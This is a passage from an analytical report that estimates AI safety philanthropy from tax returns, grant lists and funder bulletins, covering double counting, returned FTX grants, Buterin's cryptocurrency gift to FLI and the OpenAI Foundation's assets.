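In other cases, the recipient named on the return passes the money to a new organization. Good Ventures paid Redwood Research $3 million to run a shared office in the year to June 2023. This grant could account for most of the $4.34 million that Redwood passed to Constellation. If so, the same money appears in Good Ventures' grant list, Redwood's contributions and Constellation's contributions.

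Some payments to nonprofits aren't grants. Good Ventures gave Rethink Priorities $1.96 million for Epoch AI's work and also paid it $690,000 for "project consulting". The foundation included the second amount in its list of contractors. Rethink Priorities would probably record it as earned revenue, so leaving it out of both the foundation's grants and Rethink Priorities' contributions keeps the comparison consistent.

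### Donors with no grant list

Individuals don't publish lists of their gifts, and companies don't have to. When they give to a political nonprofit, they can be impossible to identify, even if the nonprofit's later spending is public. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them* describes Public First Action, a nonprofit that campaigns for AI safeguards and funds super PACs, which are political committees that can spend unlimited amounts on campaign advertising.

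Public First Action's only publicly known donor is Anthropic, whose $20 million gift can't be used to influence federal elections. The nonprofit had sent at least $5.5 million to super PACs, which must have come from other donors. Transformer could calculate the minimum these donors gave but couldn't identify them. An estimator who counts political work as AI safety can include the nonprofit's income but should leave out its transfers to the super PACs.

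### Gifts other than money

A grant can also consist of property or services. Redwood's $679,955 grant to Constellation in 2024 was mostly building improvements. Schedule I lists cash and noncash assistance in separate columns, and the cash column shows only $250,000 for this grant. It is better to use the full amount when matching the two organizations' books and the cash amount when tracing payments.

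Donated services can leave a gap that doesn't match any grant on the funder's or the recipient's return. The $224,584 of nonfinancial gifts in MIRI's 2023 audit may be an example. If the donor was a company providing free services, it may have recorded only its ordinary business costs.

### Grants that recipients returned

FTX's grants show that recipients may not keep a grant even after it has been paid. McAleese's estimate of $32 million for the FTX Future Fund excludes many returned grants because it stops at August 2022, but some recipients also gave up money from before then.

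In November 2022, ARC announced that it would return a $1.25 million grant from FTX's foundation. Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of the same amount to ARC that month. A list of awards would count $2.5 million for ARC, although it planned to keep only half. If McAleese's $32 million includes the FTX grant, it overstates the money recipients kept by $1.25 million for this reason alone.

Effective Ventures' repayment was much larger. In December 2023, its UK and US charities announced a settlement to pay FTX's bankruptcy estate about $26.8 million, the full amount they had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022. Some of that money was for causes other than AI safety, so subtracting all of it from McAleese's total would be wrong.

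A repayment can distort recipient-side estimates as well. Depending on the circumstances, an organization may record it as an expense, a reduction in income or the payment of a debt. If it is recorded as an expense, subtracting grants to others won't remove it, and the estimate will count it as spending on work. An estimator should check CAIS's later accounts for this before using its expenses.

Ordinary returned grants are much smaller. In the year to June 2023, Good Ventures got back $2.2 million from earlier years' grants, or 0.7% of what it paid out. It recorded this as revenue instead of subtracting it from grants paid, and its tax return doesn't list the organizations that sent the money back.

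### A reconciliation for CAIS in 2023

The table below starts with the awards Open Philanthropy dated 2023 and works toward the revenue CAIS reported. Its two columns show how much the comparison depends on when CAIS recorded the November 2022 grant.

| CAIS, 2023 | If recorded in 2022 | If recorded in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy's 2023 awards | $7,325,288 | $7,325,288 |
| Award from November 2022 | – | $5,160,000 |
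| Silicon Valley Community Foundation | $1,455,200 | $1,455,200 |
| Daffy | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Total from named sources | $8,830,488 | $13,990,488 |
| Unexplained remainder | about $7.3M | about $2.1M |
| Revenue reported by CAIS | $16.1M | $16.1M |

The second column leaves 13% of revenue unexplained, compared with 45% in the first. It also fits the evidence that FTX's money made up most of CAIS's income in 2022. But the smaller remainder doesn't prove the dates are right, because CAIS could have had several large donors in 2023 whose names aren't public.

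The remainder in the second column falls to about $1.2 million if the Founders Pledge grant belongs to 2023. If the Silicon Valley Community Foundation paid Open Philanthropy's February award, the table counts $1.43 million twice and the remainder rises to about $3.5 million. It would rise by another $1.87 million if CAIS recorded the exit grant in 2024. CAIS could resolve most of this uncertainty by disclosing when it recorded each of the four Open Philanthropy awards.

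## Recipient and funder totals for the whole field

A recipient-side total for the whole field requires only each group's expenses, its grants to others and the share of its work that concerns AI safety, so there is no need to find out who gave the money.

### The formula

field total = sum of [share × (expenses − grants to other organizations in the sum)] + sponsored projects + university centers

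The Future of Life Institute (FLI) spent $17.4 million in 2024, of which $8.5 million, or about 49%, was grants to other organizations. Its mission also covers technologies other than AI, so only part of its work counts as AI safety. If that share is 75%, FLI adds 0.75 × ($17.4 million − $8.5 million), or $6.7 million, to the total.

Stipends and other grants to individuals stay in the total, as do grants to organizations outside the sum.

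FLI's summary figures don't name its grant recipients. Some of them could be in the sum, so the calculation subtracts all $8.5 million of FLI's grants. Grantable finds only 12 grants, worth $6.3 million, in FLI's 2024 return. The difference may be grants to foreign groups, which returns list without names. Subtracting only $6.3 million would raise FLI's entry to $8.3 million, so subtracting the full $8.5 million is safer for a minimum.

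### A floor for 2024

The table applies the formula to ten organizations, one fiscal sponsor, one sponsored project and one university center. A dash means nothing is subtracted.

| 2024 | Expenses | Grants subtracted | Share | Counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR | $8.2M | – | 100% | $8.2M |
| Center for AI Safety (CAIS) | $7.2M | – | 100% | $7.2M |
| FLI | $17.4M | $8.5M | 75% | $6.7M |
| MIRI | $6.5M | $0.1M | 100% | $6.4M |
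| Alignment Research Center (ARC) | $9.1M | $4.6M | 100% | $4.5M |
| Center on Long-term Risk | $3.0M | – | 100% | $3.0M |
| Redwood Research | $2.9M | – | 100% | $2.9M |
| CAIS Action Fund | $2.4M | – | 100% | $2.4M |
| Cooperative AI Foundation | $2.2M | – | 100% | $2.2M |
| AI Futures Project | $0.2M | – | 100% | $0.2M |
| Ashgro (fiscal sponsor) | $2.7M | $0.04M | 100% | $2.6M |
| GovAI (sponsored project until November) | $2.7M | – | 100% | $2.7M |
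| Center for Human-Compatible AI (university center) | $2.2M | – | 100% | $2.2M |
| Total | $66.7M | | | $51.2M |

GovAI's figure is the lower estimate of what Effective Ventures spent on GovAI before GovAI left. The university center's figure is one year of its five-year grant. Redwood's figure includes its $0.7 million grant to Constellation because Constellation isn't in the table.

Adding the expenses as reported would give $66.7 million, which is 30% too high. Most of the excess comes from FLI's grants and ARC's transfer to METR.

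The shares are judgments, but they affect the total less than the grants do. If every share except FLI's were 90% instead of 100%, the total would fall by $4.5 million. CAIS may also have given money to its Action Fund, which would then be counted twice. If CAIS funded everything the Action Fund did, the total is $2.4 million too high.

Subject to those cautions, the field spent at least $51.2 million in 2024. This figure leaves out too many groups to be a best estimate.

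### What the floor leaves out

| Missing spending, 2024 | Low | High | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six more US and UK groups | $13M | $43M | $2.2M to $7.2M each |
| Groups in other countries | $9M | $19M | Staff numbers |
| Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) | $3M | $11M | A quarter or all of $11M a year |
| Other Effective Ventures projects | $1M | $11M | Spending in the year to June 2024 |
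| FLI's grants to groups outside the table | 0 | $9M | None or all of its grants |
| The rest of FLI's own work | 0 | $2M | The 25% left out above |
| Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative | 0 | $3M | Expenses in 2022 |
| Total | $26M | $98M | |

The six groups are Apollo Research, Constellation, Epoch AI, FAR AI, Lightcone Infrastructure and MATS Research. The range is based on assuming that each spent between the second-smallest and second-largest amounts in the "Counted" column for the ten organizations. This assumption is crude, and figures from the groups' own 2024 accounts should replace it.

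The estimate for other countries leaves out China, where Western donors probably fund little, and LawZero, which launched in 2025. It starts from staff numbers for 2025 and reduces them to allow for growth of about 40% a year. The CSET row assumes the center kept spending at the rate of its five-year founding grant, which had ended or was about to end by 2024.

Adding estimates of the missing amounts to the floor gives a total of $77 million to $149 million. The low end applies if nearly all the uncertain amounts are small, and the high end applies if they are all large and none of the rows overlap. Both figures leave out many small groups.

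The headcount method gives a higher estimate of $135 million to $279 million for 2024. Reducing its 2025 staff numbers in the same way implies that about 560 people worked outside companies and government that year. This range overlaps with the filings range only between $135 million and $149 million. Either the filings total is missing more spending than the table allows for, or the headcount method's cost per person is too high. Both are likely, since the headcount method probably overestimates university groups.

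### Funders' totals from 2023 to 2026

McAleese's funder-side total for 2024 is $111.2 million. His figures for 2023 include $46 million from Open Philanthropy, about $30 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) and about $4.3 million from the Long-Term Future Fund. The mid-2026 funder bulletin gives much larger amounts for the next two years:

| Funder | 2023 | 2025 | 2026, expected |
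|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) | $46M | $400M | $1,000M |
| Longview Philanthropy | – | $60M | $350M |
| SFF | about $30M | $35M | $30M |
| Macroscopic Ventures | – | $30M | $100M |
| OpenAI Foundation | – | 0 | $250M |
| Other funders listed | $4M | $29M | $50M |
| Total | about $80M | $554M | $1,780M |

The 2023 column covers only three funders, so its total isn't comparable with the others. The later columns include some money twice, because funders on the list also give to each other. The bulletin's author expected this overlap to be small.

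The 2025 total is five times McAleese's total for 2024. Part of the increase comes from counting Longview and Macroscopic, which his chart didn't include as major funders. Another part comes from the broader scope of the Coefficient Giving figure, which combines its fund for AI with one for global catastrophic risks in general. Removing Longview and Macroscopic still leaves $464 million, so most of the increase must come from Coefficient Giving.

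Coefficient Giving seems to have caused that increase by making many more grants of about the same size, rather than a few very large multi-year grants. It made 226 grants totaling $400 million, or about $1.8 million each, while its average AI safety grant in earlier years was $1.67 million. Each grant could now cover more years, however.

The figures in the 2026 column are forecasts, and their quality varies. The Longview forecast is double the growth in a running total on its website over half a year, which was about $177 million. It will be wrong if large gifts came early in the year. The $100 million forecast for Macroscopic comes from a job advertisement.

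Forecasts beyond 2026 are even weaker. Stan reported that Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, expects new AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy. That projection covers giving to every cause and depends on Anthropic and OpenAI going public.

### Why the totals for 2024 differ

McAleese's total is $60 million higher than the floor. The missing spending can be sorted by cause to see what could explain the difference:

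| Cause | Possible effect | What it consists of |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | $22M–$74M | The six groups, groups abroad, the Berkeley initiative and recipients of FLI's grants |
| Scope | $4M–$24M | CSET, Effective Ventures' mixed projects and the rest of FLI's work |
| Timing | about $2M either way, for nine groups | Income that groups saved, or reserves that they spent |

The timing figure compares income with spending for every organization in the top ten rows of the floor except ARC. After removing ARC's transfer to METR, the nine groups together took in $2.3 million more than they spent. Without FLI, whose income probably came from an old gift, the other eight spent $1.6 million more than they took in. Timing could matter more for groups outside the table, especially any that received a large multi-year grant in 2024.

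The two totals also overlap less than the $60 million gap suggests. FLI's $6.7 million most likely came from a gift that McAleese left out, and the Cooperative AI Foundation's $2.2 million came almost entirely from Macroscopic. At most $42 million of the floor could have come from funders in his total. That is 38% of his $111.2 million, so well over half of the money he counted must have gone to recipients or years that the floor doesn't cover.

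His total is near the middle of the $77 million to $149 million range, so neither estimate is likely to be wrong by a factor of three or four. The agreement doesn't confirm either one precisely, because the range is wide and some of its largest rows are based on assumed costs instead of accounts.

### The cryptocurrency gift to the Future of Life Institute

In 2020 FLI took in $0.48 million and spent $0.47 million, according to ProPublica. In 2021 it received cryptocurrency worth $665 million at the time, mostly Shiba Inu tokens. That gift is 13 times the 2024 floor for all the organizations above.

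FLI never had $665 million to spend. BingX's *Vitalik Buterin clarifies split with Future of Life Institute*, a news post from a cryptocurrency exchange, reports Buterin's estimate that the proceeds were around $500 million. He had expected FLI to cash out no more than $10 million to $25 million. An exchange's news page is a weak source, but FLI's tax returns are consistent with his estimate. Subtracting FLI's 2021 losses on asset sales from the gift leaves $541 million, and subtracting its 2022 losses as well leaves $451 million.

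The spending came later and was much smaller:

| FLI | Grants to others | Its own activities |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $372.7M | $6.3M |
| 2023 | $9.9M | $6.5M |
| 2024 | about $8.5M | about $8.9M |
| 2025 | $26.7M | $19.5M |
| Total | $417.8M | $41.2M |

Over four years, FLI spent the equivalent of 6% of the gift's original value on its own activities. A total based on income would count the whole gift in 2021, while one based on unadjusted expenses would count $379 million in 2022, 60 times what FLI spent on its own work that year.

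The 2025 figures come from FLI's audited statements. FLI received $45.2 million in contributions that year, all but about $37,000 of it from the Lightcone Foundation. FLI's executive director sits on the boards of both organizations. The foundation is separate from Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs LessWrong. The statements don't give the source of the foundation's money, but they make it more likely that a related organization holds what remains of Buterin's gift and pays it back to FLI in installments.

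If so, adding up contributions could count the same dollar four times. It would appear in FLI's income in 2021, in the foundation's income when FLI passed it on, in FLI's income again in 2025, and in the income of a group that FLI funded. The formula avoids this because it counts only what the last organization spent.

The formula can still miss spending by related organizations. FLI's 2024 return lists no pay from FLI to its president, Max Tegmark, but $457,840 from a related organization. The table omits that pay if it doesn't include the related organization.

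### The OpenAI Foundation's assets and grants

At the end of 2025 the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the AI company OpenAI, held $140.2 billion in equity in the company and rights to another $26.8 billion in shares. That made it the largest US charity by assets. These figures are from a New York Times report of 1 December 2026 on the foundation's 2025 tax return, as quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026).

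Its return for the year before looks like that of a small grantmaker. These figures are from OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2024:

| OpenAI Foundation, 2024 | Amount |
|---|---|
| Contributions | $4,433 |
| Investment income | $686,838 |
| Grants paid | $7,610,333 |
| Total expenses | $7,775,308 |
| Assets at the end of the year | $14,665,036 |

The foundation paid for its grants mostly by spending down its assets, which had been $22.7 million a year earlier. Donors gave it almost nothing in 2024. The rise to $167 billion came not from donations but from a restructuring in October 2025, which gave the foundation a stake of about 26% in OpenAI. The foundation already controlled OpenAI in 2024, but its balance sheet for that year didn't include such a stake.

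#### Why assets aren't yearly spending

The foundation has to sell shares, borrow against them or receive dividends before it can make grants from its stake in the company. The value of that stake rises and falls with the company's valuation. In 2025 the foundation awarded about $41 million in grants, 0.025% of its year-end assets.

US law generally requires private foundations to pay out about 5% of their investment assets a year. On $167 billion, that would be more than $8 billion, or 15 times the bulletin's total for all AI safety funders in 2025. The rule doesn't cover public charities, and Aprill argues in *Is OpenAI Foundation a Private Foundation?* that the OpenAI Foundation still qualifies as a public charity. An estimator therefore can't use 5% as a minimum for the foundation's giving.

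Adding the $167 billion to a field total would make it about 1,500 times McAleese's figure for 2024. The formula subtracts the grants that other groups in the sum report receiving. If those groups reported all of the foundation's grants, the foundation would add only about $165,000 for 2024. This is the right result for a grantmaker, because the work it funds appears in the recipients' accounts.

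Neither number measures safety work inside OpenAI. Brian Mittendorf, an accounting professor at Ohio State University, cautioned in WTOP's *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* that the tax forms are a poor fit for OpenAI's activities. The nonprofit's expenses fell from $51 million in 2018 to $3.3 million in 2019, when OpenAI moved its work into a for-profit subsidiary. Anyone who counted OpenAI's research as AI safety would have seen that spending disappear from the filings in one year.

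#### Sorting the grants by purpose

The 2024 return describes the foundation's grants as supporting alignment research, safety research and economic empowerment, among other things. The largest identifiable safety grants are $1 million to an AI safety fund at the Meridian Institute and $950,000 to the University of California, Berkeley, for research on controlling AI systems smarter than people. Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026) reports both grants. Grantable also lists a $333,333 grant to CAIS.

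Those three grants total $2.28 million, or 30% of what the foundation gave in 2024. The share that went to safety research is probably higher, since some of the other grants also funded it. But even the full $7.6 million is less than the $10 million in safety grants that OpenAI announced in December 2023. The company may have paid some of that itself, or the payments may have stretched over several years.

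The 2025 grants were larger but had almost nothing to do with AI safety. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI’s Foundation to Donate $40.5 Million to US Nonprofits* (2025), $40.5 million of the $41 million on the return went to 208 community groups for purposes such as job training for young people, mental health support for veterans and AI literacy. The bulletin's entry of zero for 2025 is therefore about right, and an estimator who used the return's total would overstate safety funding by roughly $40 million.

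The foundation pledged at least $1 billion for 2026 across all its causes. 凤凰网's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), a Chinese report on the same tax return, says the foundation approved $1 billion in commitments over eight months and paid out several hundred million dollars. The bulletin's estimate of $250 million for AI safety assumes that about a quarter of the pledge will qualify. The most likely source is the "AI resilience" program, which also covers natural pandemics and the safety of young users. An estimate for 2026 has to separate commitments from payments and then sort the payments by purpose.

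### Nirit Weiss-Blatt's total of over $1 billion

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who studies how people talk about technology, has mapped hundreds of university labs, nonprofits and blogs in what she calls the "AI existential risk ecosystem". She concludes that a few donors have put more than $1 billion into efforts to study or reduce existential risk from AI. This is the most widely repeated figure for the field, and it is much larger than any yearly total before 2026.

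Roytburg (2025) reported the figure in a Fortune article, *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike*, after David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, used it to argue that "propaganda money" had turned Americans against AI. The named donors are Dustin Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn, Vitalik Buterin and Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of FTX. Weiss-Blatt considers Moskovitz's Open Philanthropy by far the largest source.

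Roytburg's article doesn't give the years that the total covers or the amount from each donor. Other records can still show whether the same donors' money could add up to $1 billion:

| Source | Amount |
|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy, 2017–2023 | $336M |
| SFF, 2019–2023 | $53M |
| FTX Future Fund, 2022 | $32M |
| Long-Term Future Fund, 2017–2023 | $10M |
| McAleese's total for 2024 | $111M |
| Total without Buterin's gift to FLI | $542M |
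| Buterin's gift at its 2021 value | $665M |
| Total with the gift | $1,207M |

The total through 2024 is more than $1 billion if Buterin's gift is counted at its original value, and $1.04 billion if it is counted at the $500 million that FLI reportedly received for the tokens. Without the gift, the total through 2024 is only about half of Weiss-Blatt's figure, but adding the bulletin's $554 million for 2025 brings it to $1.1 billion.

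So it is plausible that donors have given or promised more than $1 billion in total. That figure may even be too low, because this check leaves out large cryptocurrency gifts to MIRI before 2024. However, some double counting inflates the total, since about half of the Long-Term Future Fund's money came from Open Philanthropy.

#### The same questions for every figure

A cumulative total of $1 billion and a yearly total of $111 million can both be right. Spread over the ten years from 2015 to 2024, $1 billion is $100 million a year. Comparing the figures fairly means asking the same questions of each:

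| | Weiss-Blatt | McAleese | Floor from filings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount | More than $1B | $111.2M | $51.2M |
| Period | Several years | 2024 | 2024 |
| What it counts | Money from donors | Grants awarded | Money spent |
| Buterin's gift | Names him as a donor | Left out | Only what FLI spent in 2024 |
| Main weakness | No yearly breakdown in Fortune | Misses unlisted donors | Misses many groups |

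Weiss-Blatt's total would be misleading as a measure of current spending, because it includes old grants and possibly hundreds of millions of dollars that recipients hadn't spent. The low yearly figures would also be misleading as a measure of the money available to the field. The $51.2 million floor excludes reserves, dozens of organizations and everything after 2024, so it doesn't show that the field is poor.

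#### The replies

In the reply that Roytburg quotes, Open Philanthropy's spokesperson didn't dispute the total, but defended the grants as a way to manage AI's risks so that people could enjoy its benefits. The blogger Matthew Adelstein disputed Weiss-Blatt's description of the movement as "top down" and called the reality "more fragmented and less sinister". He also argued that most people's worries about AI, such as cheating, bias and lost jobs, aren't the ones these donors talk about.

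Coefficient Giving accounts for 72% of the bulletin's total for 2025, which supports Weiss-Blatt's claim that the money comes largely from one source. But the figures don't show whether the recipients coordinate with each other, or whether they would hold the same views without that funding.

Sacks's claim depends on what the money bought, and the available filings give it little support. FLI and the CAIS Action Fund, the two groups in the 2024 floor that mainly campaign or lobby, account for $9.1 million, or 18% of the total. Adding other campaign groups could raise that share considerably. FLI's audited statements for 2025 give a more direct figure of $5.8 million for marketing and communications. Even if FLI spent all of it on warning the public about AI, that would be about 1% of what the bulletin's funders gave that year.
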